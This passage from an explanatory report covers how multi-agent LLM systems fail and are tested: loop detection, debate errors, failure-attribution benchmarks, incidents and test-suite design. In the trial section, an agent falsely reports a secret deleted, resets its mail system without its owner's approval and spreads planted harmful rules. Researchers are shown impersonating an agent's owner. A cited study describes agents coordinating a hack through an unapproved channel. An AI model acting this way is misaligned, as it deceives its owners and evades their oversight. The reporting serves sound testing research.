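Sebin and colleagues suggest that repetition is often useful in this work, because an engineer may query a measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. But the agents in the paper read saved data, which doesn't change between queries. Jha and colleagues looked for cases where an agent fetched the same data again and analyzed it in a new way, and found none. Most repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent sent again without fixing. Much of the repetition was probably wasteful, but the agents often recovered from it.

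Run length may explain why Gemini repeated itself less when it failed. Sebin and colleagues say it tends to declare success too early, and a run that ends early leaves less time for repetition. In the security puzzles, by contrast, failed runs were longer than successful ones.

These results show the limits of a loop detector. If a quarter of an agent's runs fail, the odds of failure are 1 to 3. If a detector reported step repetition at the rates measured for Gemini, an alarm would multiply those odds by 0.59/0.71, or 0.83, lowering the estimated chance of failure from 25% to 22%. An alarm for incorrect verification would multiply the odds by 0.66/0.14, or 4.7, raising the estimated chance of failure to 61%.

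A harness that ended every run that contained step repetition would therefore stop 71% of the runs that would have succeeded. Step repetition is a broader label than three identical calls in a row, so a stricter detector might do better, but testers need to try it on successful runs before letting it end runs. A cautious harness could block the repeated call, tell the model that the result hasn't changed and end the run only at a fixed limit. Sebin and colleagues still recommend loop detectors and stopping rules outside the model, which can save money even when they predict failure poorly.

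Runs can also succeed despite incorrect verification. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in half of the successful runs and 94% of the failed ones.

The three models in this comparison are no longer the newest, but the tasks remain difficult. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (May 2026) reported that leading models scored below 50% on outage tasks built from the same dataset.

### Loops in very long runs

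A six-turn window can miss a loop that takes much longer to repeat. A run of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, can use more than 20 million tokens. In the original 2025 tests, some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and some drifted into long loops of irrelevant activity. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory is not enough to explain them.

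In runs this long, measuring progress may be more useful than checking for repeated calls. An agent could write a different complaint to its supplier every day and pass all three loop tests while its machine stands empty. Tracking stock and sales would show that the agent was making no progress.

### How debates go wrong

Traces of debates show whether agents correct one another's mistakes or settle on them. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates with openly available models on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

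A language model summarized every failed debate and suggested short labels, each with evidence from the trace. Programs merged near-duplicates, and models sorted the remaining labels into six broad categories and smaller groups, with some manual editing. To check the labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. Of the errors they described in their own words, 93.4% fitted one of the detailed labels. The automatic labels also matched the final human labels well, scoring 0.91 out of 1 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones.

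Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. That number sounds more informative than it is. Whenever a debate contains an error and ends with a wrong answer, the agents have almost by definition failed to recover. Successful debates are needed for comparison, so Pitre and colleagues labeled 500 of them too and adjusted for the different mix of subjects:

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
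|---|---|---|
| Failure to recover | 37% | 94% |
| Faulty consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were just as common in successful debates as in failed ones, which supports the view that correction matters more than the first mistake. The biggest difference was in what Pitre and colleagues call persistent wrong framing, where agents keep the same misunderstanding of the question from round to round. It occurred in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

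The labeling may exaggerate these differences. The model that labeled the successful debates wasn't told how they had ended, whereas the labels for the failed debates started from summaries of what had gone wrong. A labeler told that a debate failed may look harder for a failure to recover. This bias can't fully explain the differences, because it should also have raised the figures for reasoning and evidence.

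The agents' answers before and after a debate are better evidence because they require no labels. Across six of the datasets, the majority answer was wrong at the start of 61.3% of debates and at the end of 44.2%. About a third of the groups that started with a wrong answer ended with a right one, while 9% of those that started with a right answer ended with a wrong one.

Debate made the results worse on the ethics questions, where the majority was wrong in 29.5% of cases at the start and 38.5% at the end, because agents abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Reitich's rule for an extra model call explains both results. Debate helps only when the initial error rate is above q/(q + r). This threshold is about 22% for the six datasets together and 61% for the ethics questions.

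Premature agreement tended to come before other errors. Agents that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents at the same stage of debates without early agreement. Pitre and colleagues don't claim that early agreement caused this, since a misleading question could lead to both.

Rerunning the same questions with one part of the system changed helps identify what causes failures. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Reasoning errors became less common in the larger teams, but the majority more often overruled agents that had the right answer.

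## Tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it

A MAST label such as incorrect verification names a kind of mistake, but a failed run often contains several, and a developer needs to know which one caused the failure. In a team, the agent that delivers the wrong answer is often not the one that made the mistake. The third refund agent pays out 540.40 because the first agent misplaced a decimal point, so changing the third agent's instructions would not fix the original error. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a failed web search. The last agent reports "no results found" and gets the blame, although an earlier agent had made the query too narrow.

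Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and step that caused a failure. Yu and colleagues could check REPA's answers because they had disabled the responsible agent themselves, but when failures occur naturally, the answers have to be checked against something else.

### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If τ is the recorded run and τ′ is the same run with one agent's action at one step corrected, the mistake at that step is decisive when

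Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Several mistakes in a run can meet this condition, and Zhang and colleagues then blame the earliest. In this example, three agents take five steps to handle Mei Davis's return:

| Step | Agent | Action | Outcome if a tester corrects only this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order reader | Finds the order but misspells the customer's name in its notes | Failure: the shop still refunds 540.40 |
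| 2 | Order reader | Reports a refund of 540.40 instead of 54.04 | Success |
| 3 | Policy checker | Confirms that the policy allows the return and passes on 540.40 | Success: the checker restores 54.04 |
| 4 | Refund agent | Books 540.40 without looking at the order | Success: the agent books 54.04 |
| 5 | Refund agent | Tells the customer that 540.40 is on its way | Failure: the money has already gone |

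Steps 2, 3 and 4 are all decisive, and step 2 is the earliest. So the order reader is responsible, even though the refund agent paid the money and wrote to the customer.

The table assumes that later agents respond to the corrected step in their usual way. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the later actions are instead adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means the later mistakes are corrected too, so even the misspelled name would count as decisive.

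### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in every log, which took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The paper does not report any re-runs to check whether correcting a labeled step would have made the task succeed.

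Agent-level accuracy is the share of failures for which a method identifies the same agent as the experts, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it identifies exactly the same step. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the agent and step that caused each failure in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by judging one step at a time until it found a mistake, and by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake.

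GPT-4o was best at identifying the responsible agent when it read the whole log (53.5%) and best at identifying the responsible step when it judged one step at a time (14.2%). Random guessing would have averaged about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding the step. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, step-level accuracy fell to almost zero.

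The methods' totals over many failures were more reliable than their verdicts on individual failures. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, but a method that named this agent every time would also have got that right.

### Two methods from September 2025

Software engineers have long used spectrum analysis, which searches for faults by comparing which parts of a program run in failed and successful tests. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied it to teams of agents in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*. They ran each failed task 20 more times and had a language model group similar actions across the runs. In one task, Magentic-One had to find a number in a university paper about feeding a dragon. Failed runs tended to include a badly worded web search, while successful runs used a better one.

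The basic formula gives each action a suspicion score:

S = ½ × [f / F + f / (f + s)]

Here F is the number of failed runs, and f and s are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action. Suppose 12 of 21 runs fail. A bad search that appears in 11 failed runs and one successful run scores 0.92. A planning step that appears in every run scores 0.79, and a "file not found" error that appears in only two failed runs scores 0.58. A model given only one log might well identify the file error as the cause because it looks like a fault.

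Ge and colleagues' full formula also takes into account how often an action repeats and what share of the agent's activity it makes up. The formula identified the right agent in 57.6% of the Who&When failures and the right action in 29.3%. The 29.3% figure isn't directly comparable with step-level accuracy, because a repeated search can count as one action wherever it occurs in the log. Analyzing a failure took about 105 minutes on average.

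The method works only if some runs succeed. If they all fail, s is zero for every action, and the planning step gets a perfect score of 1 only because it appears in every run. This could happen often, because repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way.

Ma and colleagues tried causal inference instead. Their method draws a diagram of which agent passed information to which, then reverses the arrows to trace a failure back to its source. In their example the cause is upstream of the failure, so the original arrows already point from cause to effect, although the paper says the reversed ones do. The method then estimates each agent's average contribution across possible teams (its Shapley value) and simulates how the task would have gone if that agent had worked properly.

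Ma and colleagues report step-level accuracy of 36.2% on the short logs and 18.2% on the long ones, but they kept only a tenth of the data for testing. That leaves about 18 failures, perhaps six of them with long logs. Their figures for rival methods match those that Zhang and colleagues published for the full dataset, so the methods were probably tested on different sets of failures. A few lucky cases could explain much of the gain.

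### What fuller traces add

The logs in Who&When show what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If the refund agent books 540.40, such a log may not show whether its input also included the original order. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs that also records every agent's instructions and inputs. It covers Magentic-One, the algorithm that assembled the other Who&When teams, and a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. Their best method for reading traces lets a GPT-4o agent look up the inputs and outputs of any step:

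| Information available | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and partial re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full traces gave an improvement of 13 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues describe as "up to 76%" relative to the starting level. These tests also gave the model the correct answer to the task or the software test results. Without that information, step-level accuracy with full traces was 26.1%.

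Early mistakes remain the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the method located 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. Yet most decisive steps in this system come early, often in the initial plan, and their effects may not show until much later.

Part of the difference from Who&When may come from a new definition. Chen and colleagues blame the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If the policy checker was supposed to check the amount, they would blame step 3 of the refund example, where the checker missed the error, rather than step 2. A strict reading of the definition could even put the blame on step 4, because the refund agent could still have looked at the order. Two methods can disagree about which step to blame and both be right under their own definitions.

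### Diagnosis through behavioral abstractions

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a tool that converts the log into a graph instead of having a model judge the raw log. Each step in the graph has a short structured summary of its purpose, reasoning, action and result. The tool then runs a separate check for each of ten kinds of failure. One check looks for actions that don't match the intention stated just before them, and another looks for groups of steps that repeat the previous group without progress. The tool keeps all the suspected failures until the end, when a model chooses the one that best explains the outcome.

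These are the results on Who&When, with the correct answer supplied to the methods that read a single log:

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Spectrum analysis (scored on grouped actions) | 55.6% | 62.1% | 23.8% | 41.4% |
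| Causal inference (small test set) | 48.5% | 56.8% | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| One step at a time, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 36.5% | 17.2% |
| AgentScope, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 38.1% | 24.1% |

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. On the short logs, the old method of judging one step at a time does almost as well as AgentScope when both use DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope has no clear advantage on either the short or the long logs. Small differences mean little, because the same method can score differently in different studies. When Bi and colleagues repeated the step-by-step method with GPT-4o on the long logs, it got nine answers right (15.5%), compared with four in Zhang and colleagues' test.

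AgentScope's published range for the short logs goes up to 77.8%, but that figure includes answers up to three steps away from the label. In a ten-step log, as many as seven of the ten steps can fall within that margin.

Bi and colleagues also planted failures in successful runs to create a second dataset, AgentErrata, of 303 traces. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the exact step where the failure occurred in about 30% of them, while the two simpler methods found it in 1% to 3%. This test favors AgentScope because the planted failures belong to the same ten kinds that its checks look for.

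Even the best of these methods identifies the wrong step in most failures. None of the studies tested a model released in 2026, so current models may do better. However, GPT-5.1's results suggest that a generally stronger model isn't always better at this task.

### When a failure has several defensible causes

An answer that these benchmarks mark wrong may sometimes be reasonable. In a Who&When log that Bi and colleagues examined, the labeled error is step 4, where a web agent read only a page of search results. That was a plausible first move, and the agents kept making progress afterward. At steps 11 and 15, the web agent was clicking the same page repeatedly. A content filter then blocked a model call and ended the run. A developer might want to fix any of these problems, but a method that identifies the loop as the error gets no credit.

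In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for a single cause misstates the task. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so blames the step where they start with code instead, while another finds both approaches acceptable and blames a later step. To measure such disagreement, the researchers had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

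These figures probably overstate the disagreement about the main cause. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so one may have included minor slips that another ignored. When Chen and colleagues' annotators each had to choose a single step, their initial agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the responsible agent was 0.72. Both scores are far above chance, but the annotators still disagreed on many cases.

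MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, ranks the steps in each log by how many experts marked them as a cause of the failure. A model reads the log three times, and its answers produce a second ranking to compare with the first. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.1 scored 0.37 on Magentic-One logs and random ranking scored 0.13. Under Who&When's single-label scoring, GPT-5.1 found the exact step in only 3.5% of Magentic-One logs when it read each log once.

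In et al. conclude that the poor results come from earlier benchmarks rather than weak models. The contrast partly supports this, since a single label hides useful answers. But their score gives partial credit for a roughly correct order. It also measures agreement with experts, and three experts can agree on a step whose correction would not have prevented the failure.

### Re-running with one step corrected

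A step is decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed. Testers can check this by restoring the run to the disputed step, correcting it and letting the agents continue. If the web-first analyst is right, the task should succeed when the agents start with a search. If correcting the later step also makes the task succeed, both analysts have found a real cause, and the tester can report both.

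Ma and colleagues tried something similar with 50 failures. A model used the diagnosis of each failure to rewrite the faulty step, and the run continued from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random changes and 15.4% without a repair. This suggests the diagnoses contained useful information. But the test set had only about 18 failures, so at least 30 of the 50 must have come from data used to develop the method.

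The 15.4% also shows why a single re-run proves little. The original runs had all failed, so these successes presumably came from running the tasks again unchanged. Models vary their outputs, and websites and other tools can change between runs. Suppose that an unchanged re-run succeeds 15% of the time and that a correction has no effect. At least one of five corrected runs would still succeed with probability

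1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

Requiring at least three successes out of five is much safer, because a wrong candidate would meet that standard only 2.7% of the time. If the tester tries three wrong candidates, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 8%.

Testing three candidate steps this way takes 30 partial runs, with five corrected and five unchanged runs for each step. At Ge and colleagues' pace, that could take up to two and a half hours for one failure. The tester also has to know what the correct action was and undo any effects on the outside world, such as a refund that has already gone through.

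Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed by checking only the three steps after a correction. A model proposes up to three suspected steps and predicts what each should have produced. The program then replays the run, steers the agent away from the suspected mistake and checks whether the next steps improve. Checking fewer steps often showed no change, while checking more let in more random variation. This replay found the right step in only about six more of the 220 failures than reading the full trace did. It also doesn't show that the task would have succeeded with the correction, which the definition of a decisive step requires.

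When correcting any one of several steps makes the run succeed, re-running doesn't show which one to treat as the cause. In the refund example, correcting step 2, 3 or 4 is enough. Fixing the order reader would prevent this particular error, while checking the amount at step 4 would also stop wrong amounts from other sources.

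## Incidents, live trials and surveys

Re-running a corrected step can show what caused a failure, but only if someone noticed the failure and kept a trace. Live trials, users' reports and surveys can show that loops and cascades happen in actual use, and sometimes how they end, but they provide little evidence of how often.

### A trial with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in February 2026. Six agents ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine. They could send email and Discord messages, run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. By default, their harness, OpenClaw, also started a turn every 30 minutes to check a to-do list, so an agent could act without receiving a message.

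Twenty AI researchers took part, and the organizers encouraged them to break the agents. Several tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. Shapira's project page lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behavior, but these counts don't give a failure rate, because the aim was to find weaknesses and the testers didn't record every failed attempt.

The setup was also riskier than OpenClaw's developers recommend. In a later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw agents are not meant to serve several users and that strangers should not have direct access to them.

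### Failures that nobody provoked

In the clearest unprovoked loop, the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. It looped because the instruction had no stopping condition, not because a tool had failed. The researchers refined the instruction over several days, first asking the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, then restricting it to unread messages.

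A limit on turns might not have prevented this, because each check of the mailbox could be a short run that ended normally. In the final fix, the mailbox records which messages are unread, so the agent no longer has to keep track.

Another apparent loop was a false alarm. Two agents kept replying to each other, so their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them to continue every few messages.

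A third case falls between ordinary use and provocation, because the researchers chose some of the topics deliberately but didn't inject the fault. They asked an agent called Quinn about politically sensitive topics, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong newspaper owner, and its answers broke off with "An unknown error occurred". When a user asked for help with the error, Quinn started the same summary again and hit the same error. The researchers blame content restrictions at the model's provider. If they are right, the fault was permanent for those topics, but the error message didn't indicate that.

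### Four attempts to start a loop

The false alarm gave the researchers the idea of causing a real loop. They made four attempts with two agents, Ash and Flux:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Ash should check for changed files until nothing has changed | Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped |
| Ash should write the time of each check into the file it is watching | Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported success |
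| Ash should compare notes with Flux | Flux treated its own messages as coming from a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes |
| Each agent should answer the other's messages and add a follow-up question | The agents talked for about an hour, then stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going |

The second result is probably the most worrying for a tester. Ash's own run ended normally, but the two programs it had started kept running, so a limit on Ash's turns would have had no effect. When a researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the programs running and offered to build a larger version.

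Shapira and colleagues originally wrote that the exchange in the fourth result lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and continued until the owner intervened. In a later version, which links to the raw logs, they corrected both the duration and the ending, writing that the exchange lasted about one hour on February 8 and that the agents ended it themselves.

Even by the original figures, the loop used only 60,000 tokens, about an eighth of what an agent processes in 30 turns of 1,000 tokens each if it rereads its whole history every turn. A loop that runs for a long time doesn't necessarily use many tokens.

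### Small mistakes that grew

In two cases, an agent's response to a small problem did much more damage than the problem. A researcher was pressuring the agent both times.

The first began when Ash published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, and Ash offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and every later offer as insufficient. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. It couldn't leave, because only an administrator could remove it. The episode ended when the owner told Ash it could stay.

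In the second case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its entire mail setup. It asked the researcher, but not its owner, to confirm. After the reset, Ash reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the online mailbox. The owner had to reinstall the mail software. This resembles the case of the refund agent that had no refund tool, where the right response was to escalate and say that nothing had happened yet.

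The false report then seems to have spread. At its owner's request, Ash wrote about the previous day on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent from outside the trial soon put Ash on an "arrests" list for having "accessed and deleted" the secret. That agent apparently believed the deletion had happened, so this looks like a small error cascade between agents with different owners.

Agents can also spread instructions that an attacker has planted. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules stored in an online document, then edited the document to add harmful ones. Without being asked, Ash shared the link, and with it the harmful rules, with another agent.

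Warnings can spread in the same way. After two other agents, Doug and Mira, exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them. Mira had been complying and said it would stop.

But agreement between these two agents was sometimes weak evidence. When an email claimed that someone had stolen their owner's Discord account, both checked by messaging that account, then treated each other's agreement as further evidence that the claim was false. They were right to reject the email, but a real thief could have replied from the account and passed their check.

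*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Testers who watch only approved channels could miss how behavior spreads between agents.

### A billion tokens in six hours

The largest loop described here came from a supervision rule rather than a failed tool call. Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision* is a software team's account of its own mistake on May 9, 2026. A supervising agent had a rule to acknowledge every progress report from a worker agent and immediately assign the next small step, with no stopping condition. Over about six hours, the agents worked through 88 numbered tasks and used roughly 1.19 billion tokens. The token figure comes from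 counters in the team's tools, not from an audited bill.

Most of the tasks tested the same login and permission checks on slightly different actions. According to the team, the first six tasks produced real progress, the next 30 produced fewer and fewer new findings, and the last 52 mostly confirmed what the team already knew. If each task used the same number of tokens, the last 52 used about 700 million in total.

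A detector that looks for identical tool calls could easily have missed this, because every task had a new name. Paduraru and colleagues propose an alarm that checks whether the amount of remaining work is falling. That might have worked better, because each finished task immediately led to another, so the number of open tasks would have stayed about the same.

Mumega doesn't say what ended the loop. The team planned to review any run that exceeded an hourly token budget and to stop when the next task differed from earlier ones mainly in its name. Mumega reports no results from these rules.

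A web post, *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, describes a loop of 5,080 short agent sessions that ran for about 15 hours without a crash or an alert. Each forwarded message started a new session, which loaded its full instructions, responded and ended normally. Another identical message then started the next session. Sessions averaged about 79,000 tokens, so a token limit on each one would have helped only if it was very tight. A limit on the total across all sessions could have stopped the loop much earlier.

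### What users report about coding tools

Posts on the support forums of two coding tools, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, describe four ways in which a loop can end:

- The user stops it. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a Cursor agent read the same part of a file dozens or hundreds of times before the user aborted the run.
- The history becomes too long for the model. In *Subagents get stuck thinking*, a helper agent ran for more than 30 minutes and used a million tokens before it exceeded the limit.
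- A single output reaches its maximum length. In *The browser subagent has been getting stuck in an infinite reasoning loop*, a model keeps changing its plan for how long to wait before taking a screenshot. Another user reports that the loop stops only when the output is full.
- The money runs out. In *Infinity request loop*, Antigravity repeated the same request and read the same files until it had used up the user's credits.

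None of these four loops ended because a guard detected the repetition. But that doesn't show that such guards rarely work, because a user whose agent stops after five repeats has little reason to post about it.

Users can also be wrong about the cause. In a post headed *WARNING*, a Cursor user reports about 96 million tokens, of which 82.9 million were repeated reading of stored text and only about 800,000 were output. The user takes this ratio of roughly 100 to 1 as confirmation of a loop. Yet agents normally reread their history on every turn. Suppose that the model writes a fifth of the text added on each turn and tool results make up the rest. After n turns, the ratio of reading to writing is

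[n(n + 1)/2] / (0.2n) = 2.5(n + 1)

An ordinary run would therefore reach a ratio of 100 to 1 after 39 turns. The user also saw long periods of activity with no new code, which is better evidence of a loop than the ratio.

*Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?* gives a more convincing explanation. The main agent can read a million tokens at once, but it gives work to a helper whose model can read much less. The harness summarizes the history when it fills a certain percentage of what the model can read, and some of the instructions can't be shortened, so the helper may have to summarize after every small tool call and make no progress. A reply suggests using the same model for both agents, or no helpers, to see whether the loop stops. A tester could run this simple controlled experiment before users encounter the problem.

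### A survey of runaway sessions

Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, surveyed 250 people online between August 27 and September 5, 2026. The respondents were directors or more senior staff who managed technology spending at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They worked in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

| Finding | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| An agent session has gone beyond its expected cost or activity | 97% |
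| A runaway session has had a material impact on budget or operations | 36% |
| Has a safeguard that stops loops and retries | 32% |
| Has defined when a person should step in, for most workflows | 46% |
| Has gone over budget on AI projects | 72% |

Cognizant promotes its own product for controlling AI costs in the same article and doesn't publish the wording of its questions. Nobody appears to have published an independent figure for comparison.

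The wording matters most for the 97% figure, because a session that costs slightly more than planned has gone beyond its expected cost even if the agent never repeated itself. Cognizant's own description of a runaway session includes both agents that loop and agents that retrieve more data than they need.

The 97% is also a share of organizations, not of sessions. If each session independently has a chance r of exceeding expectations, the chance that a company with n sessions has seen at least one is

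1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 10,000 sessions per company, this reaches 97% when r is about 0.035%, or one session in 2,850. With 100 sessions per company, r would have to be about 3.4%. The survey doesn't give the number of sessions per company, so its result could reflect either a rare problem or a common one.

The 36% figure is more informative because it counts only cases with real consequences, although respondents may have interpreted "material" differently. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Cognizant gives no response rate, and managers who had experienced a costly failure may have been more willing to take part.

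The survey also can't show whether loop safeguards work. At most 3% of the organizations had never had a session exceed expectations, so at least 29% had both a safeguard and such a session, or about nine in ten of those with a safeguard. Some may have installed the safeguard only after such a session, and others may have had expensive sessions that didn't involve a loop. To test the safeguards, Cognizant would have to compare losses before and after organizations installed them, or between otherwise similar organizations with and without them.

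### Why reports can't give a rate

The number of incident reports depends on how many failures people notice and how many of those they describe in public, as well as on how many occur. Imagine two coding tools that each complete a million runs:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a loop | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Loops that users notice | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports, if one user in 100 writes a post | 10 | 10 |

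Tool A loops ten times as often as tool B, but both have the same number of reports. Tool B might even look worse if its users were more active on the forum. Successful runs don't appear in these reports, so a tester can't work out how often a tool loops without knowing the total number of runs.

Expensive incidents are more likely to reach the press, whatever caused them. TechRadar's *Scaling smart* mentions an unexpected bill of $1.8 million for one Amazon team and a rumored bill of $500 million for an unnamed company. It doesn't attribute either bill to a loop. An agent could run up a large bill through ordinary work if nobody had estimated the cost properly.

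Quiet failures can go unnoticed for days, even by the people who run the system. *The studio*, a chapter of an online book, describes an agent system that produced nothing for six days. The harness had been sending a reasoning setting to models that didn't support it, so the model service rejected the requests. The system had no alert for when it failed to write its output, so the silence looked like normal operation. The developers fixed the problem with two lines of code, one that sent the setting only to models that accept it and one that added the missing alert.

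## Building a test suite and checking that it measures what it claims

Unlike incident reports, a test suite can give a failure rate, because the tester counts every run. Whether that rate is meaningful depends on which cases the suite contains, how many runs it includes and whether the planted faults actually tested the agent.

### What official and industry guidance recommends

The most detailed official advice is in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026 and updated to version 1.5 in May. IMDA advises organizations to test how agents respond to errors and edge cases, whether they follow company policy, and whether they call the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. It recommends testing agents individually and together, in realistic environments, with varied data and repeated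 runs. The section on testing doesn't specify a number of runs or an acceptable failure rate.

Singapore's framework is non-binding, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the country has no legislation specifically on the use of AI. MDDI's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), said that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agentic applications. IMDA does not appear to have published them yet.

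OWASP (2025), an open community of security experts, publishes a list of the ten main security risks of agents. The list is also advice, since OWASP is not a regulator. The eighth risk is cascading failures, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarizes as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. The company SecureFlag, whose page on these risks cites OWASP, recommends quotas, progress caps and circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that acts. A circuit breaker cuts off further calls when something keeps failing.

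Amazon's cloud business gives more practical instructions in AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*. It divides failures into three groups:

- A component fails, for example when a tool times out.
- Coordination breaks down, for example when a message gets lost or arrives twice, or when two agents wait for each other forever.
- The business process changes, for example when an approval comes late or the accounting system rejects a refund.

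AWS thinks testers miss the last group most often, because every program is working and monitoring shows nothing wrong. It recommends turning each incident into a new test and blocking any version of an agent that handles failures worse than the previous version. AWS calls this block mandatory, but this is a vendor's advice to its customers, and AWS recommends its own products for the job.

### One suite for three agents

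The returns desk has an order reader, a policy checker and a refund agent. A suite of 1,000 runs might look like this:

| Part | What the tester runs | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cases | 60 ordinary requests without faults, five times each | 300 |
| Tool faults | 30 combinations of request, fault type, persistence and other factors, ten times each | 300 |
| Edge cases | The six refund cases and their four clear versions, ten times each | 100 |
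| Planted message errors | Five errors at each of the two handovers, ten times each | 100 |
| Whole-system runs | 200 conversations in a copy of the shop's systems | 200 |

The standard cases should include the requests used in the tool-fault and message-error tests, so that every faulted run can be compared with clean runs of the same request. For the planted errors, the tester can also run the policy checker alone on a recorded message with the wrong amount. This takes less computation than running all three agents and shows where the error gets through.

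Whole-system runs test for problems that no single conversation would reveal. Two customers who share an account might request a refund for the same order at the same moment, and the agent in each conversation could find that nobody has refunded it yet. These runs should also include changes in the business process, such as a manager's approval that arrives a day late.

To score so many runs, a program needs exact rules. Paduraru and colleagues call such rules contracts and check them against the trace. Some apply to a single step and others to the whole run. The returns desk could use these:

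- An agent must compare the amount with the order record shortly before any refund.
- Only the refund agent may call the refund tool.
- The amount of unfinished work must fall at least once in every ten steps, unless the run ends.

When a program finds a broken contract, it can report the first step that broke it. That step may not have caused the failure, but it gives the developer a place to start.

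Paduraru and colleagues also count a fault as contained if the system detects it within a set number of steps, responds within a further set number, and still delivers an answer that meets all the contracts. The containment rate is the number of contained faults divided by the number injected. A system could raise this rate by transferring every customer to a person, so the rate needs to appear beside the clean-run results.

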